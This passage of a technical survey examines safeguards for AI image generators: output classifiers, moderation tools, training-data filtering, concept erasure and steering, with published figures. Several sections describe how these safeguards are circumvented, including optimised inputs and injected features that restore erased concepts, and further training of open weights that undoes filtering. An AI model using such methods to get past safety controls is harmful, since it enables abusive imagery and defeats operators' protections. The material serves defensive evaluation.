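*Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) tested a simple classifier that works from a text encoder's output. The classifier caught 94.5% of unsafe terms and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms. It wrongly flagged 27.0% of harmless terms from subjects close to unsafe ones, including historical conflict and medical emergencies. A language model that considers the whole request should make fewer of these mistakes, but a short prompt often doesn't show whether the picture is for a history lesson or for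 harassing someone.

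## Checking the finished picture

When an operator cannot predict a picture from its prompt, an output classifier can inspect the picture after the model draws it. The minimum error for prompt-only filters does not apply to this check, because the classifier judges the actual image the user would receive. If a rule concerns what an image depicts, the classifier's remaining mistakes come from failing to recognise something in the picture or from uncertainty about what the rule covers.

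People also disagree about what such rules cover, so no classifier can agree with all of them. In the CERTH study, Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured agreement among their raters with Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters reached 0.85 for sexual content and for violence and 0.80 for self-harm, but only 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate speech. One picture that divided them showed a rally with British flags, which some might see as hostile to outsiders and others as ordinary patriotism.

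### Comparing a picture with fixed concepts

The checker that accompanied early versions of Stable Diffusion, from 2022, relied on CLIP, whose encodings of pictures and phrases are directly comparable. The checker stored encodings of a fixed list of prohibited concepts. It encoded each finished picture and withheld it if

$$\cos(E(i), c_k) > \tau_k$$

for any concept $k$ on the list. Here $E(i)$ is the encoding of the image, $c_k$ is the encoding of the concept, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for that concept. With an invented threshold of 0.20, a picture with a similarity of 0.23 would be blocked and one with 0.18 would pass.

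This takes little computing, and a developer can add a concept to the list by encoding a phrase and choosing a threshold for it. But the checker can recognise only images close to a listed concept. Giakoumoglou and colleagues note that many filters have concentrated on sexual content and covered violence and gore poorly. The checker also handles compositional harm poorly, because CLIP's encodings barely capture it.

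### Training on small offensive regions

For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI kept CLIP's image encoder but replaced the fixed list with a small model that learned to turn the encoding into a safety score. The encoder was frozen, so training changed only the small model. Because that model learned its own boundary between racy and harmless pictures, it depended heavily on correct training labels, and OpenAI had to replace the labels it had first taken from prompts.

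Another difficulty was that some violating images were harmless except for one small area. CLIP condenses the whole picture into a single list of numbers, in which a small area may have little influence. OpenAI therefore made training images that were offensive only in part:

1. It selected 100,000 racy and 100,000 harmless images, choosing those that an earlier classifier had scored most clearly, so that few labels would be wrong.
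2. In each harmless image, it replaced a random region covering 20% of the area with a racy image.
3. In a copy of the same harmless image, it filled the same region with another harmless image.

The copies made the classifier rely on what a pasted rectangle contained. Without them, it could have learned that any pasted rectangle meant a racy picture.

OpenAI tested successive versions on 64 difficult racy images, many with small offensive regions, and on images from DALL·E 3's early trial. Each row below adds one change to the version in the row above.

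| Change to the classifier | Difficult images caught, out of 64 | Recall on early-trial images |
|---|---|---|
| None (first version) | 1 | 73.5% |
| Better training settings | 7 | 83.0% |
| Corrected labels | 24 | 89.8% |
| More images with corrected labels | 31 | 92.5% |
| Images with pasted regions | 41 | 92.5% |
| Three crops of each picture | 50 | 93.9% |

The pasted regions helped with ten more of the difficult images but did not change recall on the early-trial images, probably because few of those had such a small offensive area.

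In the last change, OpenAI had the classifier score three overlapping squares of each picture and keep the highest score. It had been examining only the central square, so it missed anything near the edges of a wide or tall image. With this change, the first version of the classifier caught only two difficult images, up from one. Examining more of the picture helped much more once the classifier could recognise what was there. Keeping the highest score can also add blocks, including wrongful ones, but cannot remove any.

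The final version still missed 14 of the 64 images, and it covered only one rule. OpenAI used another classifier for public figures. With this design, an operator needs labelled pictures for every new rule and must retrain the classifier if a rule changes substantially.

### Applying a written policy to a picture

A multimodal model, which takes both text and images as input, can check a picture against a written policy. It reasons in words about whether the picture breaks the rules. The safety reasoning model in ChatGPT Images works this way.

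An operator can change what such a model blocks by editing the policy, often without collecting new pictures. The model can also use knowledge that isn't needed to detect racy images, such as what a historical symbol means or whether a diagram gives instructions. But results depend on how the operator instructs the model. GPT-5.4 caught far more harmful pictures when Zhu and colleagues gave it specific questions instead of a general policy.

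OpenAI has also changed what it counts as a failure. According to its card for Images 2.0, it moved from checking pictures against a list of prohibited categories towards judging whether they carry a real risk of harm. A picture that counted as a failure before might now be acceptable, so results from different years are hard to compare.

Specialised classifiers are still useful alongside the general model. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, with guidance on fitting the classifier into a wider child-safety system.

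### What each check caught in ChatGPT Images 2.0

The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April 2026, provides the best public evidence on how much an output check adds to a prompt check. For each image from 3,112 adversarial prompts, OpenAI recorded whether either check would have blocked it. An automated grader judged every image ten times, and OpenAI counted an image as violating if the consensus was that it broke the policy.

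In standard mode, the 3,112 prompts produced 685 violating images. Thinking mode produced them less often, so OpenAI repeated the prompts until it had 6,944 images, 464 of which were violating.

The card gives the totals for each check and for both together. The number that only the image check caught is the combined total minus the prompt check's total, which is 129 (658 − 529) in standard mode and 184 (406 − 222) in thinking mode.

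| Result for violating images | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| All violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image check only | 129 (18.8%) | 184 (39.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check only | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
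| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In standard mode, 27 violating images got past both checks. The prompt check alone would have let through 156, and the image check alone 87. In thinking mode, 58 got past both checks, while the prompt check alone would have let through 242 and the image check alone 107. The image check was more effective in both modes, but the prompt check still caught violating images that the image check missed.

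The prompt check lost much more of its recall in thinking mode than the image check did. Thinking mode probably makes obvious requests safe more often than subtle ones, so the remaining violating images would come mainly from prompts that are hard to recognise. Details it adds from the web may also appear in the finished picture even if nothing in the prompt suggested them.

#### Whether the two checks fail on the same images

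Two checks protect a service best if one tends to catch what the other misses. If their errors were independent, the share of images that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates. For standard mode, this is

$$(1 - 0.873) \times (1 - 0.772) = 0.029,$$

or 2.9%, and the observed share was 3.9%. For thinking mode, the expected share is 12.0%, and the observed share was 12.5%. In numbers of images, both checks missed 27 instead of the expected 20 in standard mode, and 58 instead of 56 in thinking mode.

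The gap in thinking mode is small enough to be chance. The gap in standard mode is borderline significant. In a standard chi-squared test, independent errors would produce an association at least this strong just under 5% of the time. So the checks may share some blind spots, but most of their errors do not seem to coincide.

Two checks could also share blind spots because some types of content are harder to detect than others. Suppose half the violating images belong to an easy category, where each check misses 5%, and half to a hard one, where each misses 25%. If the errors are independent within each category, both checks miss 0.25% of the easy images and 6.25% of the hard ones, for an average of 3.25%. Each check misses 15% overall, so multiplying the overall rates would give only 2.25%. The extra percentage point arises because both checks do worse on the same category.

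On a live service, the image check runs only on pictures whose prompts passed the prompt filter. In standard mode, it caught 129 of the 156 violating images from such prompts (83%), compared with 89% of violating images from prompts the filter would have blocked. In thinking mode, the figures were 76% and 78%. An operator who measured the image check on its own would slightly overestimate how well it works behind a prompt filter.

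#### What the figures leave open

The prompts were adversarial, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary users receive violating images. The table in OpenAI's card also gives no false-positive rate, because it counts catches only among images that the grader had marked as violating.

The grader may also make mistakes. If it resembles the safety reasoning model, the two could miss the same kinds of violation. Those images would not count among the 685 or the 464, so the image check's recall would look higher than it was. Ten judgements reduce the grader's random errors but cannot correct a mistake it makes every time.

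The card also does not specify how much information the image check could get from the prompt. The safety reasoning model receives the prompt as well as the picture, and if it used the prompt to interpret the picture, part of its 87.3% came from the prompt. The model would still be as useful to OpenAI, but a check that received only the picture might do worse.

### Later versions

OpenAI gave no separate figures for each check in Images 2.5. Violating images reached the user for 1.09% of the adversarial prompts with the Sunburst version of Images 2.5, 1.41% with the Flare version and 1.64% with Images 2.0. The differences are not statistically significant, so the test does not establish that Images 2.5 lets fewer violating images through than Images 2.0.

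The test prompts affect the results at least as much as the version does. In the tests for its own card, Images 2.0 let through violating images in about 0.9% of attempts in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. It did worse on the later prompts, which may have been harder.

The total of 1.09% for Sunburst also combines very different results across types of content. The last column of the table below gives the share that the system blocked among requests that did not end in a safe picture. This share equals the system's recall only if every block was correct.

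| Content requested | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown | Blocked, out of those without a safe picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The system blocked nearly nine out of ten sexual prompts, and very few of the resulting violations reached a user. Most prompts about wrongdoing ended in a safe picture, but more than a fifth of the rest led to a violating picture that the user would have seen. A picture that helps someone commit fraud may be harder to recognize than nudity because it can look like ordinary paperwork.

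Several of these rates are based on very few images. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a test of 193 prompts, which would make 0.52% a single image. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts. Sunburst let no violating images through in that category, but zero out of 39 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November, so the results for 2.5 apply to the previous version. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for 2.6 that covers safety evaluations and safeguards.

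### Ready-made moderation tools

Smaller companies and websites that cannot train their own safety model can use an existing moderation tool. In October 2026, Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared three such tools with their human ratings: OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon Rekognition (a commercial image-analysis service) and ShieldGemma (an open safety model from Google). The Moderation API is separate from the safety reasoning model in ChatGPT Images.

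Each tool flagged images that scored above 0.5. Each cell below gives precision (the share of flagged images that the raters considered harmful) followed by recall.

| Content | OpenAI Moderation API | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 98.2% / 30.4% | 64.7% / 70.7% | 10.0% / 20.1% |
| Violence and gore | 93.4% / 68.6% | 93.7% / 63.4% | 59.3% / 37.2% |
| Self-harm | 93.3% / 14.9% | 17.5% / 64.9% | 9.4% / 58.5% |
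| Hate speech | 3.5% / 4.3% | 100% / 6.8% | 22.4% / 56.0% |
| Stereotypes | 5.2% / 8.2% | 0% / 0% | 9.9% / 31.7% |

OpenAI's tool was almost always right when it flagged sexual content, but it missed more than two-thirds of such content. Rekognition caught far more, but about a third of its flags were wrong. No tool caught more than 71% of any type of content.

#### Thresholds that are too high

OpenAI's tool had an AUC of 92 for sexual content and 95 for self-harm, so it scored a harmful image above a harmless one more than 90% of the time. Many harmful images still passed because they scored below the default threshold of 0.5, which makes the tool look much less capable than it is. An operator could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, but would also get more false alarms.

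The results also depend on counting mildly sexual or violent images as unsafe, many of which a tool designed for a more permissive policy is meant to allow. The recall figures cannot be compared directly with the 87.3% for ChatGPT Images 2.0, both for this reason and because the images and categories differ.

#### Hate speech and stereotypes

Changing the threshold would not help the tools detect stereotypes, because all three had an AUC between 46 and 49, slightly worse than random guessing. For hate speech, OpenAI's tool scored 49, Rekognition 53 and ShieldGemma 64. ShieldGemma's recall for hate speech was 56.0%, but it also flagged many images that the raters did not consider hateful. The raters found hate speech in about 16% of the images, so the tool's precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 40% of all the images.

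The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI's and Google's tools, which had no category for hate speech or stereotypes in images. The researchers instead used each tool's highest score in any category, which tests whether it flagged the picture for any reason. A hateful picture without blood or nudity may not fit any of their categories. Rekognition was right every time it flagged hate speech but caught only 6.8% of it, as one might expect of a tool that recognises a few well-known symbols.

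Giakoumoglou and colleagues found pictures that none of the tools had flagged, despite their overt hateful content and references to known hate groups. In some cases, part of the hostile meaning was in text that the generator had misspelled or distorted but a person could still read. Recognising stereotypes often required knowing how a particular culture has mocked a group of people. The researchers also suspect that the tools' makers trained them mostly on real photographs, which would make the tools less reliable on generated pictures.

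#### Uneven recall across generators

A tool's recall can also depend on which generator made the picture. OpenAI's tool flagged 45.8% of the images made from sexual prompts by AbsoluteReality, a community-made variant of Stable Diffusion marketed as able to draw sexual content. It flagged only 10.4% of those made by FLUX.1. But people who rated 50 images from each model found sexual content in 54% of AbsoluteReality's and 66% of FLUX.1's.

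Fifty images per generator are too few to show which of the two was worse, but the ratings make it unlikely that FLUX.1 was four times safer. Its sexual images may have been milder, or the tool may have been less sensitive to FLUX.1's style. In either case, an operator who compared generators using only this tool could badly underestimate how often FLUX.1 produces images that a stricter policy would prohibit. The same problem could arise when a company replaces its generator but keeps the old output check.

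### Computing and delay

An output check can run only after the picture is generated, so the operator pays to generate images that nobody will see. This waste is small on a service where nearly all requests are harmless. If the check withholds one picture in a thousand, a thousandth of the computing spent on generation is lost. Checking the other pictures costs more. OpenAI generates 4 billion images a week, so it has to check more than 6,600 a second.

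A prompt filter can reduce these costs, but only if it is cheap enough. Let $c_p$ be the cost of checking a prompt, $c_g$ the cost of generating an image and $c_i$ the cost of checking it. If the filter blocks a share $b$ of requests, it saves computing when

$$c_p < b\,(c_g + c_i).$$

Suppose generating and checking a picture costs 100 units, and the prompt filter blocks 1% of requests, which saves an average of one unit per request. A small text classifier that costs a tenth of a unit per request would save money overall, while a language model that costs five units would make the service more expensive to run. The operator may still want the language model for safety, since a prompt check catches some violating images that the image check misses.

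Users also care how long they wait. OpenAI advertises that the Flare version of Images 2.6 can produce a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. A one-second output check would lengthen that wait by a sixth. Showing the picture as it forms would make the wait feel shorter, but the user would see some of the image before the check had finished.

An operator can reduce cost and delay by running two output checks in sequence. A small classifier scores every picture, and only those above a low threshold go to a slower model that reasons about the policy. This works if the small classifier ranks pictures well, as OpenAI's moderation tool did for sexual content, violence and self-harm. For stereotypes, the same tool would pass many harmful pictures without sending them to the slower model.

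### When users run the model themselves

An output classifier offers no protection once someone downloads an open model and runs it without the classifier. Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that a person who wants many harmful pictures needs only an open language model to write the prompts, an open image generator and a consumer graphics card.

A website that runs an open model for its visitors can keep the check in place, because the visitors don't control the program. Social networks can also scan pictures when people upload them, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues chose their three tools to represent this kind of protection. An upload scan can stop a picture from spreading on the network, but the person who made it already has a copy. The scan also works with less information than a check inside the image service, because the network usually receives the picture without the prompt or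 conversation that produced it.

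## Changing what the model can draw

Someone who downloads an open model can run it without the output check, but not without the changes its developer made to the weights. A developer can make such changes by filtering the training data, erasing a concept from the trained model, or training the model to answer a bad request with an acceptable image. A company that runs its own model can also steer the denoising away from unwanted content. These four interventions are meant to lower each prompt's violation probability, $q$, which a prompt filter leaves unchanged.

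### Filtering the training data

A model trained on few pictures of a certain kind should be worse at drawing them. Before training DALL·E 2, released in 2022, OpenAI removed graphic violence and sexual content from a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned images. It trained classifiers on a few hundred examples per category, had people label more of the difficult cases, and set the thresholds to favour recall over precision, because it could always train the model on more images later but would struggle to remove what the model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images did not violate the content policy.

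OpenAI tested the filters by training one version of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it, but it also amplified a gender bias. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, while the filtered version drew almost only men.

A filter meant to remove nudity and violence also changed who appeared in pictures of company bosses. This may have happened because filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and the word "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested that the original collection might show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

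To correct this, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each remaining image the weight

$$v(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}.$$

If an image has a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so it counts four times in training. OpenAI gave the example of a collection that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, and doubling the weight of every dog makes the two equal again. With the real weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values. Reweighting cannot restore a kind of picture that the filter has removed completely.

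For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. This gave the company more training data and reduced the model's bias against drawing women, who were over-represented among the sexual images the broad filters removed. The model presumably also learned from more borderline images, so the later safeguards had more to block.

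Filtering training images has often reduced unsafe output without eliminating it. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit images and trained the model from scratch, which took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues then ran the 4,703 I2P prompts through it for *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), and a nudity detector flagged 417 images, compared with 796 from version 1.4. The model in *No Safe Dose*, trained only on images that a safety classifier had passed, also drew some unsafe ones. Some unsafe output comes from images that the filters missed, and some may come from models combining things they learned separately.

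### Removing children from the training data

Deleting known abuse images from the training data may not prevent a model from generating sexual images of children, because a model that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult sexual content could combine the two. Child-safety organisations, including Thorn, therefore recommend removing images of children from any training set that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations.

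Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses. Like the prohibited content, it combines a child with something the model can learn from pictures of adults. If removing children from the data works, the filtered model should have great difficulty drawing a child wearing glasses.

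Creţu and colleagues first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best one combined a model that answers questions about pictures with a long list of words to look for in the captions. It found 93.9% of the child images in its test set, but also flagged 35.0% of the images without children. The researchers then used this method to filter two public collections.

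| Collection | Images before filtering | Share removed | Child images left (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 2.3 million | 27.2% | At least 9,800 |
| LAION-Face | 34.3 million | 26.7% | About 519,000 |

Even at 93.9% recall, the method would leave millions of child images in the billion-image collections that developers commonly use. Checking every image by hand would be extremely expensive.

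The researchers then trained image models on the filtered and unfiltered collections and had people judge the results. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection for closed models, which outsiders can use only by sending prompts. Raters were significantly less confident that pictures from the filtered models showed a child wearing glasses. The children they did recognise looked about 15 on average, compared with about 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models.

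But a user needed at most 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of getting the proxy from the filtered CC3M model, and at most 9 from the LAION-Face model. The formula for repeated attempts puts the success rate of a single attempt at roughly 22% to 31%. Creţu and colleagues expect the rate to be higher for commercial models, which learn from far more images and generalise better.

Filtering the training data did not protect open models in these tests, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further. After a short period of further training, the number of attempts needed returned to the unfiltered model's figure for LAION-Face and to one more than that for CC3M.

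A person who can retrain the model can get around even a perfect prompt filter. To simulate such a filter, the researchers used Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. Neither the character's name nor 20 descriptions of it, each tried five times, produced a picture of Sprigatito. After further training on images of the character, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures.

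Filtering also affected harmless subjects that often appear with children. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the collection's playground pictures included children. Both filtered models drew mothers who looked older, and the LAION-Face model more often drew mothers and women as paintings or in other stylised forms. A standard measure of overall image quality showed hardly any significant change, so a developer who relied on it would probably have missed these effects. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed two of the problems for LAION-Face but created new ones for CC3M, including fewer recognisable playgrounds.

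The models were small, and glasses are a much simpler addition than the content they stood for, so the attempt counts may not apply to that content. Creţu and colleagues also tested filtering alone, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers can combine filtering with checks on prompts and finished images.

### How concept erasure works

Retraining a large model for every new rule would be too expensive, so concept erasure edits the trained model instead. Gandikota and colleagues developed one of the standard methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs a short description of the concept but no pictures.

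ESD starts with two copies of the model, one fixed and one that learns. At each training step, the learning copy uses the concept's name to produce a partly denoised array. The fixed copy makes two estimates of the noise in that array, $c_t$ with the concept's name as the prompt and $u_t$ without any prompt. These give a target:

$$g_t = u_t - \lambda\,(c_t - u_t)$$

The difference $c_t - u_t$ is what the concept's name contributes to the estimate. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of this difference, and ESD subtracts it. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the erasure and is usually 1. Training then adjusts the learning copy to make its own estimate for the concept, $\hat{c}_t$, match the target. In the notation used here, the training objective that *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives for ESD is to minimise

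$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{c}_t - g_t \rVert^2,$$

the squared distance between the estimate and the target, averaged over many arrays and denoising steps.

Suppose the fixed copy estimates 0.20 at one position without a prompt and 0.24 with the concept's name. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is 0.16. If training reaches the target and leaves the estimate without a prompt unchanged, naming the concept changes the estimate by −0.04 instead of 0.04. With a guidance strength of 7.5, the original model would have given 0.20 + 0.30, or 0.50. The trained model gives 0.20 − 0.30, or −0.10, so guidance pushes the picture away from the concept instead of strengthening it.

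Gandikota and colleagues derived the target from a statement about probabilities. If $P(x)$ is the original model's probability of producing image $x$, the edited model's should be proportional to

$$\frac{P(x)}{P(c \mid x)^{\lambda}},$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the image shows concept $c$. With $\lambda = 1$, an image that shows the concept with probability 0.9 is divided by a number nine times as large as one with probability 0.1.

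The method has two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model. It can remove Van Gogh's style from pictures whose prompts name him while leaving other styles nearly unchanged. ESD-u changes the other layers, which contribute to a visual concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, because the removal has to work even when the prompt doesn't ask for nudity. ESD-u can therefore also act on associations the model has learned.

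"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" (2023), which introduced the erasure method ESD, described its removal of concepts as permanent and said that even a user with access to the weights could not circumvent it. Later tests contradict this for ESD and most other erasure methods.

### Whether the concept is gone

An edited model may have lost a concept, or it may only have stopped responding to the concept's name. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the first removal and the second avoidance. To distinguish them, they applied seven erasure methods to ten kinds of object and three art styles. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. Its last column instead gives the share of unrelated concepts that the edited model still drew recognisably.

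| Method | Prompt names the concept | Specially optimised input | Picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

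All seven methods appear to work when the prompt names the concept, but four failed in roughly a third to more than two-thirds of cases when a search algorithm had optimised the input to bring the concept back. Gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely, did best on both tests but also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

In the fourth column, the original model performed the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model performed the rest. This test can overstate how much of the concept the edited model has retained, because the unfinished picture already contains information about it. An optimised input may also supply such information.

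Three edited models almost never drew the erased concept with a sampler that adds no fresh noise during denoising. With standard samplers that do add noise, the concept returned in 13% to 21% of tests, so an erasure that looks complete under one setting may not be complete under another.

A prompt that only describes an erased concept can also be enough to make the model draw it. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, using prompts that named the concept and prompts that only described it. For ESD and MACE, another widely used method, they found the following shares of images that still showed the erased concept.

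| Erased concept | Prompt | Original model | After ESD | After MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | Name | 94.3% | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Everyday objects | Long description | 76.8% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| Unsafe content | Name | 52.9% | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| Unsafe content | Long description | 39.4% | 29.3% | 34.5% |

Erasure still prevented more than half of the pictures of everyday objects that a long description would have produced, but MACE reduced the share of unsafe pictures only from 39.4% to 34.5%. Both methods worked best on prompts that name the unwanted content, which are also the easiest for a prompt filter to catch.

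Erasing a broad category often leaves its members untouched. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, using 5,056 prompts about objects and their sizes, colours and materials. The models still drew bicycles after "vehicle" was erased and a large pizza after "food" was erased. For eight of eleven categories, prompts for members still produced them about 80% to 100% of the time. Content policies usually prohibit broad categories such as graphic violence, so a developer might have to list the members one by one, as with a blocklist. Saha and colleagues found that erasing a list of variants one after another worked better than erasing them all at once.

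In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, to find features that responded less to a concept after a model was edited to erase it. During generation, they added the original model's response on those features to the edited model's activity, without changing the prompts or the edited weights.

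The researchers could test 67 combinations of six erasure methods and 13 concepts. An automatic detector identified the erased concept again in 40 of them. The concept returned in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of 39 for art styles, copyrighted characters and logos. Adding the same amount of signal to randomly chosen features had little effect.

The count of 40 is probably too high, because it includes any combination that passed either of two versions of the test. The detector also accepted some fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. In a sample that people judged, 10 of 20 pictures showed a recognisable cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. More fundamentally, the added signal came from the original model, so the edited model may have drawn the concept partly from information the test supplied. Shi and colleagues leave open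 how much of a concept survives erasure.

### Damage to harmless concepts

Erasing a concept also makes the model worse at drawing things that the developer wanted to keep. In tests by Saha and colleagues, the original model drew about 92% of such concepts correctly, while the edited models drew 53% to 67%. The damage was greatest for concepts closely related to the erased one. After the researchers erased "blue couch", for example, none of the edited models whose images they showed could still draw a blue chair.

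An erased object's attributes can also move to something else in the picture. When the prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, a model with benches erased drew a wooden bird. Such transfers occurred in about 35% of the original model's pictures and in 52% to 61% of the edited models' pictures.

Wei and colleagues found less damage with simpler prompts. After MACE erased an object, the model drew 91.6% of random other objects and 79.4% of similar ones, down from about 94% for both. Erasing bicycles, for example, made motorbikes harder to draw. Some methods did much more damage to art styles. After ESD erased a single style, the model reproduced 31.3% of randomly chosen other styles, down from 67.5%.

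Erasing a concept can change the balance of men and women in a model's pictures, as data filtering did for OpenAI. Wei and colleagues measured how much more closely pictures of "a person" resembled pictures of men than pictures of women. ESD raised this score from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the type of concept erased. It is hard to tell from this scale how visible the change would be to users.

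Newer methods may be more precise. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one graphics processor, with little effect on the celebrities it was meant to keep. But a particular face is a much narrower target than violence or nudity. The method's test on objects also used prompts that named the erased object, and older methods already did well on such prompts.

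### Turning a bad request into an acceptable picture

Safety tuning changes how a model responds to a request but may leave its underlying abilities intact. Examples include Kumar and colleagues' retraining against offensive words and the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0.

In OpenAI's April 2026 test, 22.0% of the images from instant mode (the standard mode) violated the policy before any blocking, compared with 6.7% from thinking mode. OpenAI had trained thinking mode to turn bad requests into safe ones.

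The drop of about 70% hardly changed how many violating images users would have seen. Of 1,000 images from instant mode, about 220 violated the policy and the checks missed 3.9% of those, leaving 8.7. Of 1,000 from thinking mode, about 67 violated it and the checks missed 12.5%, leaving 8.4. So the training mostly prevented images that the checks would have caught anyway. It was still useful, because a person whose request the model converts gets a picture instead of a refusal, and because the protection depends less on the later checks.

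Such a partial improvement can make a prompt filter's task harder. If a prompt has a $q$ of 0.9, a filter that blocks it is wrong about one image in ten. If training lowers $q$ to 0.5, the prompt leads to fewer violating images, but the filter is wrong half the time whether it blocks the prompt or allows it.

The protection may also depend on how a request reaches the generator. If the conversion happens during the reasoning in thinking mode, the generator may still be able to draw everything it could before.

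### Steering the denoising

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the calculation for one image at a time. A method called safe latent diffusion adds a third noise estimate, $h_t$, for a prompt that describes unsafe content. In simplified form, the combined estimate becomes

$$e_t = u_t + \eta\,(p_t - u_t) - k_t\,(h_t - u_t).$$

The first two terms are ordinary guidance. The last term subtracts the direction that leads towards unsafe content, as ESD does during training. The factor $k_t$ varies across the array and is zero wherever the picture is not moving towards such content. Suppose $u_t$ is 0.20, ordinary guidance gives 0.50, and $h_t$ is 0.23. With $k_t = 5$, the method subtracts 0.15 and the result is 0.35.

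Choosing $k_t$ is difficult because a single description of unsafe content covers many different visual features. According to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), weak steering fails to remove the content, while strong steering also suppresses harmless features and makes the picture worse.

DALL·E 3 avoided some of this trade-off by steering only on a second attempt, after its output classifier had detected a racy image. Most requests never reached a second attempt, so strong steering could not degrade their images.

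The launch version's 0.7% rate on OpenAI's leading prompts does not isolate the effect of steering, because OpenAI did not publish the early version's rate and had made other changes by launch. Steering also cannot help with pictures the classifier fails to recognise. If OpenAI used the same classifier to score the test, the 0.7% would leave out those pictures too.

A person who runs an open model can switch steering off, as Gandikota and colleagues pointed out when they proposed changing the weights instead.

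### Whether changing the model removes the cause

The argument for changing the model is that a violating picture can appear only if the model can draw it. Prompt filters and output checks leave that ability in place and try to catch its results. If a developer removed the ability, no prompt or seed could produce such a picture, whatever associations the model had learned.

Some evidence, including the Sprigatito test, suggests that completely removing a subject from the training data can prevent prompts from producing it. Creţu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which GLIDE's developers trained a model without any pictures of people and then could not get it to draw a person. But few users would want a generator that cannot draw people, and developers have not come close to removing narrower subjects as completely.

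The main objection is that a model able to combine concepts can rebuild what the developer removed. This objection is strongest when prohibited content consists of permitted parts. A developer could stop the model from drawing a cartoon bear outside a prison camp by removing either bears or camps, but most policies allow both. Erasing only the combination would mean repeating the process for an enormous number of pairs, and the loss of blue chairs along with the blue couch suggests that each erasure could damage related concepts.

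The reply is weaker for a subject with a specific design. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not draw Sprigatito from 20 descriptions, and copyrighted characters and logos were among the concepts that Shi and colleagues recovered least often. Current generators follow descriptions much more closely, so they might rebuild such a character better from its parts. With an open model, users can instead restore the missing subject through further training.

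Changing the model is therefore the only one of these approaches that lowers $q$ itself, and it lowers $q$ considerably for many prompts. In tests, however, it falls well short of removing the model's ability to draw unwanted content, especially nudity and other unsafe material.

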